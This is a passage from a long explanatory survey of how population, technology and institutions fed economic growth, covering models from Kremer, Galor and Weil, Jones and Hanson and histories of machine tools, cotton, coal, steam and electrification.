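They used the time since people in each country had taken up farming as a stand-in for its technology. An early start gave people longer to develop writing, metalworking and transport. Ashraf and Galor allowed for differences in land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. They then estimated how much a 1% longer history of farming raised population density and income:

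| Year | Countries | Effect on population density | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | +1.01% | +0.11% |
| 1000 | 26 | +0.83% | +0.07% |
| 1500 | 31 | +1.34% | +0.16% |

All the effects on density were statistically significant, and none of the effects on income were. The density result also held in a larger sample of up to 147 countries. Some unknown advantage might have caused both early farming and dense population, so Ashraf and Galor ran another test based on how many wild species suitable for domestication each region had in prehistoric times. This test gave a larger estimated effect on density.

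The income result is less certain. For 1500, the margin of error runs from about −0.1% to +0.4%, so an early start may have made people somewhat richer. The income estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone was poor, the test would partly measure his assumption, but he denied doing this. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with better data or larger populations, the income effects were between 0.12% and 0.29%, still well below those on density. The findings are good support for the link from technology to population, but they don't test whether a larger population improves technology.

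### How rising incomes broke the loop

Income cannot stay at subsistence if technology improves fast enough. With $\alpha$ at two-thirds, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income constant. If technology improves by 0.1% a year, population needs to grow by only 0.3%. At 2% a year, it needs to grow by 6%, which is more than human births allow even if nobody dies. Since technology accelerates in the model, income must eventually rise.

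In a fuller version of his model, Kremer let population growth increase with income up to a point and then fall. This produces the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as incomes rise. Economists have suggested that as wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income when they spend time on children. They have also suggested that parents may prefer to educate a few children well. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, compares the proposed causes and dates the start of the worldwide transition to the end of the 19th century.

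Better technology still raises output after the transition, but the gain goes into higher incomes and no longer increases the number of potential inventors. If $\varphi$ is below 1, growth fades once population levels off, unless the number of researchers keeps rising for some other reason, such as more schooling.

Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) adds schooling to the feedback loop between population and technology, and produces three periods of history from one model. In the Malthusian period, technology improves slowly and population growth absorbs the gains. In the post-Malthusian period, technology improves faster and population growth absorbs only part of the gains, so incomes rise slowly. In the modern period, incomes rise quickly while population growth slows or turns negative.

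In Galor and Weil's explanation of the changes, larger populations and better-educated people both speed up technological progress. Fast progress makes education more valuable, because people have to cope with unfamiliar techniques. Parents therefore have fewer children and invest more in each. Population growth creates the conditions that end it, and by then education has taken over as a source of new ideas. But years of schooling cannot keep rising forever, so this loop also has a limit unless educated people keep getting better at research in some other way.

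### Was an industrial revolution inevitable?

In Galor and Weil's model, the growth of population and technology eventually produces something like an industrial revolution without any outside change. Robert Lucas's 1998 model needs an outside change that makes education more rewarding. Charles Jones took a position between them in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, final version 2001).

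In his model, people divide their time between working and raising children. As wages rise from a very low level, they have more children, because they can more easily afford the basics. At higher wages they have fewer, because each hour spent on children costs more in lost earnings. Death rates fall as people consume more. Researchers produce ideas according to the idea equation, with $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\varphi = 0.5$. A third of the returns from production go to land.

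Incomes can keep rising only if new ideas raise them faster than the crowding of land lowers them. With Jones's numbers, each 1% of population growth eventually raises technology by 1.5%, while crowding lowers income by a third of 1%, so income rises by nearly 1.2%. If crowding had the stronger effect, technology could improve for ever without an industrial revolution. The effect of ideas is stronger exactly when $B$ is positive in Kremer's formula, so the feedback that accelerates population growth in Jones's model also eventually allows people to escape from subsistence.

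Jones started a simulation in 25,000 BC with 3.34 million people and ran it in 25-year steps. Consumption per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose sharply around the time of the Industrial Revolution. But the simulated population was too large throughout. With his values, $B$ is about 0.58, so a population 100 times as large grows only about 15 times as fast. Kremer's regression implies that it grows 100 times as fast, so something besides population had to explain the rest of the acceleration.

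Jones attributed it to property rights, which he represented by the share of output that goes to inventors. In his model this is also the share of workers who look for new ideas. He set it at 5% for the 20th century and, for each earlier period, chose the value that made the simulation match the population data. Where population had grown too slowly for any value to work, he set the share to zero and reduced the productivity of the whole economy.

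In the resulting simulation, people produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the 20th century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Jones divided the increase into three factors:

- A larger population multiplied the number of new ideas by 108.
- Existing knowledge, which made research easier, multiplied it by 4.
- A larger share of output for inventors multiplied it by 245.

He then reran the simulation with the inventors' share fixed at its 19th-century value of 0.4%. An industrial revolution still happened, but more than 300 years later. He concluded that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the values he had chosen, but that the one that occurred, with its rapid rise in living standards during the 20th century, was not.

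The simulation also gets the demographic transition wrong. In it, world population growth peaks in 2025 instead of the early 1960s, and population reaches almost 26 billion in 2100, more than twice what the UN expects.

The factor of 245 is the weakest part of the argument, because Jones did not measure what inventors earned in any century before the 20th. He had about as many adjustable values as data points, so matching the population figures perfectly did not test the model. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The inventors' share is zero from 500 BC to AD 600 and again from 1600 to 1700, so in the simulation nobody produces a new idea during most of classical antiquity or in the century when Newton and Leibniz developed calculus. Population grew slowly in those years because of wars, epidemics and other disasters, but Jones fitted the model as if the cause were a lack of invention.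 Like Solow's residual, the factor of 245 includes everything the rest of the model does not explain. Better institutions may account for much of it, but Jones's data cannot separate their effect from that of other causes, such as the spread of scientific methods.

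## How economic historians explain the feedback loops of the Industrial Revolution

Economic historians have followed particular industries to explain what Jones's simulation does not, asking how one invention led to the next. Their accounts contain few equations, but they show where a feedback loop begins, what can stall it and how long each round takes.

### Machine tools and shared techniques

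By the early 1960s, economists had concluded that technological change explained much more of the rise in American incomes than extra labour and capital did. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the American economist Nathan Rosenberg traced part of this change to the makers of lathes, drills and other metal-shaping machines.

In about 1820, machinery making was not yet a separate industry. Textile mills and gun makers built their own machinery in workshops attached to their factories. As demand grew, some workshops began selling to outsiders, and eventually some firms made only machine tools.

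Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars serve quite different purposes, but their manufacturers all have to cut, drill and grind metal accurately. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one of these manufacturers could sell the solution to the others.

One of his examples comes from the American Civil War. Workers at a musket factory in Providence, Rhode Island, were filing the spiral grooves of their drills by hand, and the factory's superintendent asked the toolmaker Joseph Brown for a better method. Brown designed a milling machine that could cut many kinds of spiral as well as gears. His firm, Brown & Sharpe, later sold it to makers of locks, sewing machines, printing presses and locomotives. The firm also made sewing machines and had trouble with their hardened steel parts, so it developed a precision grinder, which car makers later found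 useful.

Each new industry gives toolmakers more customers, as in Smith's loop between markets and specialisation. It also brings them new problems, and solving these improves the tools they sell to older industries. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the same analysis to computing, where suppliers also build up a pool of knowledge that many kinds of customer draw on.

Rosenberg's evidence consists of case histories, so it shows that solutions spread, but not how fast they spread or how much they added to growth. He also chose a field where convergence was unusually strong, whereas a better milling machine did little for farmers or bakers.

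### Bottlenecks and the next invention

The historian David Landes described a different link between inventions in *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969). When one stage of production speeds up, it strains the stages before and after it, and manufacturers look for ways to relieve the strain.

Landes's main case is cotton. Before mechanisation, it took about five spinners to supply one weaver. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 worsened the shortage of yarn by making weavers faster. Merchants who wanted more yarn had to send raw cotton further into the countryside, and Landes thought higher pay could even reduce output, because some cottagers chose to work less. In the 1760s James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, and Richard Arkwright developed the water frame. Yarn then became plentiful and the bottleneck moved to weaving, a shift Marx had described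 a century before Landes.

Inventors would turn from spinning to weaving as spinning got faster, because weaving would then account for more of the labour. If cloth takes five spinners and one weaver, doubling the speed of weaving saves half a worker out of six, or 8% of the labour, while doubling the speed of spinning saves 42%. Once spinning is ten times as fast, the same cloth needs half a spinner and one weaver. Doubling the speed of weaving then saves 33%, and doubling the speed of spinning again saves 17%.

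In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg made the idea more general. He pointed out that industrial societies solve only some of the problems that people happen to formulate and pursue, and that these are a small fraction of the problems they could solve. Bottlenecks help determine which problems people take up. Around 1900, for example, a new steel allowed cutting tools to work much faster, but existing machines were too weak to use it at full speed, so toolmakers redesigned the machines' frames, gears and drives.

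A bottleneck does not guarantee an invention, however. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and for decades manufacturers dealt with the extra yarn by hiring more handloom weavers. Britain still had roughly a quarter of a million of them in the 1820s. For centuries, India had also needed many spinners for each weaver, but nobody there invented a spinning jenny. Landes's mechanism helps to explain the order of the inventions, but not why people responded to bottlenecks by building machines.

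### Coal, pumps and iron

The English historian E. A. Wrigley thought the most important limit was energy. He developed the argument from the 1960s and set it out in full in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). In what he called an organic economy, food, fuel, clothing and most building materials come from plants and animals, so they all compete for land. Growth in one makes the others more expensive. Wrigley thought this negative feedback loop was why Smith and other early economists did not expect growth to last.

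Coal removed the competition for land. Wrigley calculated that an acre of woodland supplies as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Replacing the coal mined in 1750 would have taken woodland covering about 13% of England. Replacing the coal mined each year by the middle of the 19th century would have taken about one and a half times the country's area.

Mining coal in quantity meant digging below the water table. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a mine near Dudley. His engines wasted most of their fuel, but mines had plenty of small coal that nobody would buy. Deeper mines supplied more coal, and ironmasters learned to smelt with coke, which is baked coal, instead of charcoal. Cheaper iron then lowered the cost of engine parts and, later, of rails for carrying coal.

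The career of the ironmaster John Wilkinson illustrates the feedback between ironworking and steam power. In 1774 he patented a machine for boring cannon, which was accurate enough to make cylinders for James Watt's improved steam engine. By 1776 one of Watt's first engines was blowing air into Wilkinson's furnace.

China had some of the same ingredients much earlier. Ironworkers in the north used coal in the 11th century, when the country produced 125,000 tons of iron a year, according to a disputed estimate by the historian Robert Hartwell. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), pointed out that the large northern coalfields were fairly dry and far from the richest region. Miners there worried more about fires than floods, so they had less need for pumps.

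In 2007, Gregory Clark and David Jacks challenged the importance of coal, arguing that English miners could have dug far more of it in 1700 at little extra cost, and that output grew mainly because demand grew. If they are right, the pump contributed less to cheap coal than Wrigley's loop implies. This criticism affects Wrigley's claim about land less, because that claim depends only on how much coal people burned.

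### The dynamo and the factory

In 1987 Solow joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in *Computer And Dynamo*, a short version of which he published in 1990, that someone in 1900 could have said much the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. David noted that the effect of Edison's first central power stations on productivity took some 40 years to appear.

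As Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, David found that electricity lit only 3% of American homes at the turn of the century. Its share of factory power was also small, and estimates from his later papers and from Devine (1983) show how it grew:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
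| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. When factories switched to electricity, many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Under the next system, group drive, several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The biggest gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor.

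David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Owners could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and could alter one department without stopping the others. But these changes required a new factory, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked.

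The price of electricity also took time to fall. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Larger power stations and wider networks lowered costs, which attracted more factories. State regulation also contributed by freeing power companies from town governments and making it easier for them to build regional networks.

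Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions.

David also offered a mathematical reason for the delay. Suppose a new method halves costs and its share of output follows a logistic curve. Productivity growth then peaks when the share reaches about 59%. When the share is only 5%, the method adds about a seventh as much to productivity growth as at the peak, even though its share is growing faster in percentage terms.

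David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to the combination of electrification and changes in the labour market. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to prices in about a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) provides more direct evidence from individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. It finds that manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not. It also links delays in electrification to the slow development of power transmission and financial markets.

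David warned against using the dynamo to forecast the computer's effects. The two technologies had spread at similar rates at similar stages, but he thought such resemblances were more likely coincidence than a sign of a shared mechanism.

### Why each side may wait for the other

In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg turned histories like these into a theory of general-purpose technologies, such as steam or electricity, which many industries use and which keep improving. Their improvement encourages those industries to innovate, and the resulting innovations make it worthwhile to improve the technologies further.

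The same connection can also keep everyone from investing. For example, a company could develop a better electric motor for 10 units of money, and ten factories could each spend 3 on rebuilding to use it. A rebuilt factory with the new motor saves 6, of which it pays the motor company 2. If everyone invests, the motor company receives 20 and makes a profit of 10, and each factory makes a profit of 1. But a factory that rebuilds without the new motor loses 3, and the motor company loses 10 if it develops the motor and no factory rebuilds. So each does best not to invest if it expects the others not to.

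Even with good expectations, some worthwhile investments are not made. Suppose rebuilding one of the factories costs 4.5 instead of 3. Society would gain, because rebuilding saves 6, but the owner keeps only 4 of that saving, so she does not rebuild. The motor company then has a smaller market and less reason to improve the motor, which hurts the other factories too. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that an economy left to itself will tend to develop such technologies too little and too late.

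A new technology can stall when its suppliers and the industries that could use it each wait for the other to invest. A large early customer can break this deadlock. The American military and space programmes bought semiconductors before most industries had a use for them. Electricity had early customers in lighting and streetcars, so power companies did not have to wait for factories to rebuild for electric power.

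The theory explains why a strong loop may take decades to start, but economists have applied the label very broadly. Richard Lipsey and two colleagues listed examples from the waterwheel to the laser and the internet, and included ways of organising work, such as mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept was getting out of hand, since history may be too short to have contained so many separate revolutions.

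### How little steam added at first

The British economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam had added to the growth of British output per worker. A technology that earns a small share of national income can't add much to growth even if its use is expanding quickly. Between 1800 and 1830, for instance, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of less than 0.02 of a percentage point. Crafts then added the savings from cheaper and better engines, and did the same for railways:

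| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about 80 years after Watt's patent of 1769. Even then it was smaller than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. These figures make it unlikely that steam drove a sudden take-off of the kind Rostow described.

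Steam power spread slowly because it was expensive for a long time. In 1800 Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power, and steam did not catch up until 1830. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. It then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, as engineers learned to build safe boilers for high-pressure steam. The coal needed to produce one horsepower for an hour fell from about 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with his engine, 5 in the mid-19th century and 2 in the early 20th. (Crafts's text mistakenly gives these amounts per year.) The coal needed thus halved about every 35 years, whereas the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two.

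Crafts's method counts only the direct gains from steam and leaves out benefits that other industries got without paying for them, such as being able to cluster factories in large towns. He argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power, but they may have been large afterwards. Including them would raise the estimate of steam's effect and probably make that effect look even later.

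Although steam's role was small, Crafts (2002) found that technological change as a whole, including the new machines that embodied it, accounted for the entire acceleration in British output per worker. Without technological change, living standards would have fallen as the population grew. The coal, steam and iron loop was therefore real but very slow, and other inventions drove most of Britain's early growth.

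### Did high wages make invention pay?

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that those inventions appeared in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap, so it was worth inventing machines that replaced workers with capital and fuel. Marx had made a similar point about the American stone-breaking machine that English employers did not want.

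Allen's clearest comparison is for the spinning jenny. A jenny cost 70 shillings in England, where a woman earned about 6¼ pence a day by spinning. In France it cost 140 livres, and a spinner earned about 9 sous a day, so she had to work more than twice as long to pay for it. Allen assumed that a spinner worked the equivalent of 100 full days a year, that the jenny tripled what she could spin in a day and that it lasted ten years:

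| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny, in days of a spinner's earnings | 134 | 311 |
| Days of work saved each year | 67 | 67 |
| Upkeep each year, in days of earnings | 13 | 31 |
| Yearly return on the investment | 38% | 2.5% |

In India, where wages were lower still, the investment lost money. Allen argued that because inventing a machine is also expensive, nobody would try to invent one where so few people would buy it.

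His account of steam contains a feedback loop. British mines could afford Newcomen's wasteful engine because their coal was so cheap. Engineers who ran these engines then found ways to save fuel. Eventually the engines used so little coal that they paid for themselves even in countries where it was expensive, and Britain lost the advantage that cheap coal had given it in using steam.

Ugo Gragnolati and two colleagues objected in 2011 to the assumption that a spinner with a jenny would make the same amount of yarn in less time. She could instead work as long as before and sell three times as much. Using Allen's figures, this raises the return on a jenny in France to more than 50% a year if the price of yarn stays the same. The price would fall as more people bought jennies, but the comparison still depends heavily on what spinners did with the time they saved.

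Other historians have challenged the wage figures. Judy Stephenson examined the accounts of London building contractors and found that labourers and craftsmen received 20% to 30% less than the daily rates historians had been using, because the contractors kept the difference. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of hand spinners' pay and concluded in 2019 that spinners were badly paid and that their wages had not risen much before the spinning jenny appeared. Allen disputed their findings.

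If an English spinner earned 4 pence a day and Allen's other assumptions hold, a jenny would have cost her 210 days' earnings and returned about 17% a year. That is less than half his estimate, though still well above his figure for France. So lower English wages weaken his explanation but don't overturn it, unless French wages also differed from what he thought.

Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda raised a more basic problem in 2014. They argued that British workers produced more than French ones because they were better fed and more skilled. An employer who pays 50% more for a worker who produces 50% more has no special reason to replace her with a machine.

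### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, asked why growth continued after the first inventions. His answer, summarised in The Statesman's *Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion, and Peter Howitt win 2025 Nobel Prize* (2025), depends on the distinction between knowing why something works (propositional knowledge) and knowing how to do it (prescriptive knowledge). A recipe for making steel is prescriptive, and the chemistry that explains it is propositional.

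Mokyr argued that people who use a technique without understanding it find it hard to improve, because they don't know which changes are worth trying or when the method will fail. Nicolas Appert, for example, worked out how to preserve food in sealed containers by about 1800, but nobody knew that heat killed microbes until Louis Pasteur's work half a century later. Canners had to find safe cooking times by trial and error.

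From the 18th century, scientific and practical knowledge increasingly advanced each other. Natural philosophers had learned about atmospheric pressure from experiments with air pumps, and Newcomen's engine used that pressure. The engine then raised questions about heat that helped to create thermodynamics. Crafts notes that after 1850 the theory of heat explained why high-pressure engines saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into developing them.

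Mokyr also stressed how easily people could find out what others knew. Encyclopedias, scientific societies and public lectures brought craftsmen and scholars into contact. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested this part of his argument in 2015 and found that French cities with more subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie* grew faster after 1750, but not before. Ordinary literacy did not predict faster growth. Subscribers might have been drawn to cities with good prospects, but the timing fits Mokyr's account.

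The jenny is harder for him to explain, since it needed skilled carpentry but no science. His explanation works better for the later 19th century, when steel, chemicals and electricity depended on research, than for the earlier cotton inventions. Allen's works best for those early inventions but explains little about why progress continued once wages and fuel prices had changed. The two explanations therefore conflict less than the two historians' exchanges suggest.

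In October 2025 Mokyr received half of the Nobel prize in economics, and Aghion and Howitt shared the other half for their model of creative destruction. According to Nobel Prize (2025), the award's official website, Mokyr had described how scientific breakthroughs and practical applications strengthen each other in a "self-generating process". According to the same source, this process also needs a society that is open to new ideas and allows change, because it threatens established interests. In a longer paper quoted by INOMICS, the committee emphasised that the conditions for lasting growth "were not jointly present prior to the Industrial Revolution".

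The committee described the result as stable rather than accelerating growth. Crafts's figures for Britain are consistent with this. Total factor productivity grew by about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 0.75% between 1831 and 1873. Its growth rate then stayed at 0.75% until the end of the century, even though science and technology were strengthening each other throughout.

### Growth that died out

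Many earlier societies had also grown quickly for a time. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone called these periods of growth efflorescences in a 2002 article. His examples include northwestern Europe in the 12th and 13th centuries, the Dutch Republic in the 17th and China under the Qing dynasty in the 18th. Population, trade and output rose together for several generations, and people often became richer. Then growth slowed, usually leaving the society at a higher level than before.

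These periods also had feedback loops. Dutch merchants built better ships, which lowered the cost of trade and enlarged the market for shipping. Windmills sawed timber for the ships, and farmers who could import grain specialised in dairy products. In the Yangzi delta, Chinese families combined rice with cotton and silk for distant markets. But once farmers had specialised and merchants had connected the markets, further specialisation and trade brought smaller gains. Dutch productivity had stopped growing by the 18th century, as Romer's figures showed.

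Goldstone thought Britain's growth in the 18th century might have ended the same way. It continued, in his view, because British engineers, trained in mechanics and experiment, kept finding new uses for steam in mines, mills, ships and railways. He saw this as partly an accident of British culture and geology, not the natural result of a rich market economy.

Mokyr also attributes the end of earlier growth spurts to negative feedback, in which growth creates the interests that stop it. Wealth attracts invaders and tax collectors, and successful trades form guilds that keep out new methods. It is hard to say whether this feedback or exhausted opportunities did more to end the Dutch boom, because the Republic also fought several expensive wars.

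On either explanation, a loop lasts if each round creates new opportunities as well as using up old ones. Specialisation alone does not sustain a loop, as Young's mathematical note had suggested. But it is much easier to tell in hindsight whether a loop met this condition. Someone watching Amsterdam in 1650 would have seen fast growth, new techniques and a society fairly open to ideas, but would have struggled to know whether the growth would last.

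### A growth spiral with six steps

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) argues that the modern loop will also end, and badly. He borrows a model from the physicist Brandon Carter in which a rare event requires several unlikely steps, and the chance that all $k$ steps have happened by time $t$ rises in proportion to $t^k$. Naudé counts six steps to the Industrial Revolution, including a large population, useful knowledge and cheap energy. He argues that the economy then entered a "growth spiral" that, like a tumour, will continue until it overwhelms its host.

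The steps are a reasonable summary of what historians have proposed, but the data do not support a count of six. When Naudé fits $t^k$ to estimates of world output before 1700, he gets a $k$ of 0.6 instead of 6. He then replaces the estimates with new ones calculated from $k = 6$, so the new estimates cannot be evidence for six steps. It is also unclear why output should follow a formula for the probability of an event. Naudé's account also puts one of the steps, the demographic transition, before 1700, about two centuries earlier than Galor dates it.

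The spiral is ordinary exponential growth. Naudé estimates that the world economy grew by an average of 1.84% a year from 1750 to 2023, which gives a doubling time of 38 years. An average cannot show whether a feedback loop was speeding up growth.

He also calculates that an artificial superintelligence could bring growth of 35% a year, and that waste heat would then boil the oceans in about 26 years. His own formula gives 30 years. He gets 26 because his final division leaves out his assumption that energy use grows only nine-tenths as fast as output. Both figures require energy use to keep growing at a constant rate until it has risen about 12,000-fold, although the heat would have killed the people and stopped the machines long before then.

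## One accelerating curve or several separate jumps (1998 to 2026)

Most economic historians treat the Industrial Revolution as a change in how economies grew. In their view, growth jumped a few times and held roughly steady in between. In Kremer's model, the Industrial Revolution is one stretch of a curve that had been bending upwards for a million years, as growth sped up with every rise in population until the demographic transition broke the link. Researchers have argued about this since 1998 using much the same long series of estimates, which are guesses for most of the world before 1500.

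### A million years of world output

Roodman credits the economist Bradford De Long with the first million-year series for gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), De Long multiplied Kremer's population figures by income per person. For income he used Angus Maddison's estimates, which began in 1820.

For earlier periods, De Long calculated income per person from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that the same relationship held in the earlier periods.

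Everything in the series before 1820, including the income figures, therefore comes from population estimates. De Long's preferred figure for output rises about 15,000-fold between one million BC and 1800, while population rises 7,200-fold and income per person only doubles.

Roodman objects that De Long took the relationship from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence and applied it to one when they weren't. De Long's method also fits poorly with Maddison's later estimates, in which income per person fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000, then rose by a quarter by 1500. De Long's method puts most of the rise before 1000 and very little after it.

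De Long also tried to allow for new kinds of goods. He reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he credited the economy with an extra fourfold gain since then. He called this somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without it. His figures imply these doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time of output | Without the new-goods adjustment |
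|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 10,700 years | same |
| 5000–1000 BC | 1,100 years | same |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 650 years | same |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,070 years | same |
| 1000–1500 | 680 years | same |
| 1500–1800 | 190 years | same |
| 1800–1900 | 38 years | 60 years |
| 1900–1950 | 26 years | 36 years |
| 1950–2000 | 15 years | 18 years |

Growth clearly accelerates from top to bottom. But between 5000 BC and 1500, output grew more than 100-fold while its doubling time showed no clear trend. Most of the later dispute is about this period.

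### Where the ancient numbers come from

De Long noticed that almost all authorities give similar figures for ancient populations, but warned that this did not make the figures correct. The figures agree largely because each author copied or adjusted the work of earlier ones. Kremer, Maddison and Roodman all relied on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. In the introduction, Jones and McEvedy jokingly admit that they sometimes "pulled the figures out of the sky".

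In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) examined the sources and methods behind the atlas's numbers. For Burma, the atlas cites a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet it gives populations back to 400 BC. It sets Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. For 35% of countries, it uses the same growth figure for the whole period between AD 1 and 1000. Guinnane quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called the atlas "largely a work of imagination" for the years before 1820.

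The most serious problem for anyone fitting a growth curve is circularity. McEvedy and Jones preferred a low world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. A researcher who finds a smooth upward curve in the data may be finding McEvedy and Jones's assumption. Guinnane mainly criticises economists who use the atlas's figures for individual countries. Some errors in those figures may cancel out in a world total, but the choice of a low figure for AD 1 affected the world total directly.

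Changing a single population estimate can reverse the pattern. Kremer puts the population in 5000 BC at 5 million, but De Long mentions one author whose estimate was about eight times higher. With 5 million, population grows slowly between 10,000 and 5000 BC and much faster over the next 4,000 years. With 40 million, it doubles about every 1,500 years in the earlier period and about every 12,000 years in the later one, so growth slows sharply just as farming spreads.

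Estimates for the time before farming are weaker still. Kremer and De Long used Deevey's figures from 1960. The economist Robin Hanson replaced them with newer ones, including Kenneth Weiss's estimate that there were half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman checked the arithmetic and found that the numbers Weiss had multiplied, 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometre, give 9.7 million people. Roodman reports that when he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained an error.

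### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson thought the long series looked like a sequence of separate exponentials. He called each one a growth mode, a long era of growth at a roughly constant rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) models each mode as a sector of the economy that grows at its own fixed rate. A new sector starts out too small to notice, but it grows faster than the older ones, so it eventually becomes the largest part of the economy and total growth speeds up to match it.

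He first added the sectors together and found that he needed four of them. The third had a doubling time of 58 years and did not correspond to any obvious era. Its job in the equation was to smooth the passage from farming to industry. He therefore tried a more flexible way to combine two sectors, $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{output} = (x^{a} + y^{a})^{1/a}$$

When $a$ is 1, this is simple addition. A higher $a$ makes the switch between modes sharper, and an $a$ close to zero spreads it over a long time. The best fit had a sharp switch from hunting to farming ($a = 2.4$), which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. The switch from farming to industry was very gradual ($a = 0.09$). Hanson suggested that farming and industry had helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

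This version needs only three economic modes. For comparison, Hanson put the growth of animal brains before them:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4860 BC | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
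| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | over 590-fold so far |

The model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But the model of modes has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only three, so the model should fit better even if history had followed a hyperbola with random noise.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. World output rose 37-fold over the next century. The four-sector sum predicted a 35-fold rise, and the version he preferred predicted a 22-fold rise. The 37-fold figure includes De Long's adjustment for new goods, without which output rose about 19-fold.

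Growth since 2000 has not moved towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. In the preferred version, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so total growth that year is the average of their two rates, about 5.5%, up from about 5% in 2000. According to Roodman, gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Adding the 0.7 of a percentage point that De Long's adjustment was worth in the late 20th century raises this only to 4.4%.

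### From three jumps to a fourth

Hanson assumed that each jump in speed is a random draw from the same distribution, so the three jumps in the table can be used to estimate the fourth. Dividing 6.3 years by 150, 250 and 145 gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

In June 1998, Hanson's email to a discussion list, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), had predicted a much wider range of doubling times, from one month to four years, perhaps within 50 years. The range later narrowed because he counted the Industrial Revolution differently. The four-sector sum splits it into two small jumps, of about 15 times and about four times. If the next jump is as small as those, output will double every one to four years. The later version merges them into a single jump of about 145 times, so every past jump in the sample is large and the slower forecasts disappear.

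Roodman describes the final version of the paper, from December 2000, as predicting a doubling time of days. That is close to the May version's figure of 1.3 weeks, or about nine days. The important change, from years to weeks, came from a choice about how to model one event.

To estimate when the next jump would come, Hanson assumed that growth modes last for similar amounts of growth. One way of measuring that growth gave three sample dates, two of which, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. Another gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a jump was likely within a century if faster growth was possible at all.

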